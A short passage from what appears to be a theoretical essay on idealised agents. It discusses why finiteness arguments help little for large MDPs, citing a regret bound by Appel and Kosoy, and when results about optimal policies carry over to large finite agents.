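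Finiteness also helps little in practice when the numbers are large. Appel and Kosoy point out that an exact description of the physical world as an MDP would need an astronomical number of states. Their regret bound for robust MDPs grows with the number of states to the power 3/2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million states would require more than 10¹⁸ episodes before the bound fell below 1 per episode.

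The argument from finiteness is stronger if value is continuous and the space of policies is compact. Suppose the values of a sequence of agents with increasing memory approach the supremum. If all optimal policies share a property of the first n steps, the result about early behaviour implies that every deterministic agent late enough in the sequence has it too. The idealised theorem then applies to large but finite agents, at least for those n steps. This argument fails in the button problem, where value is not continuous.
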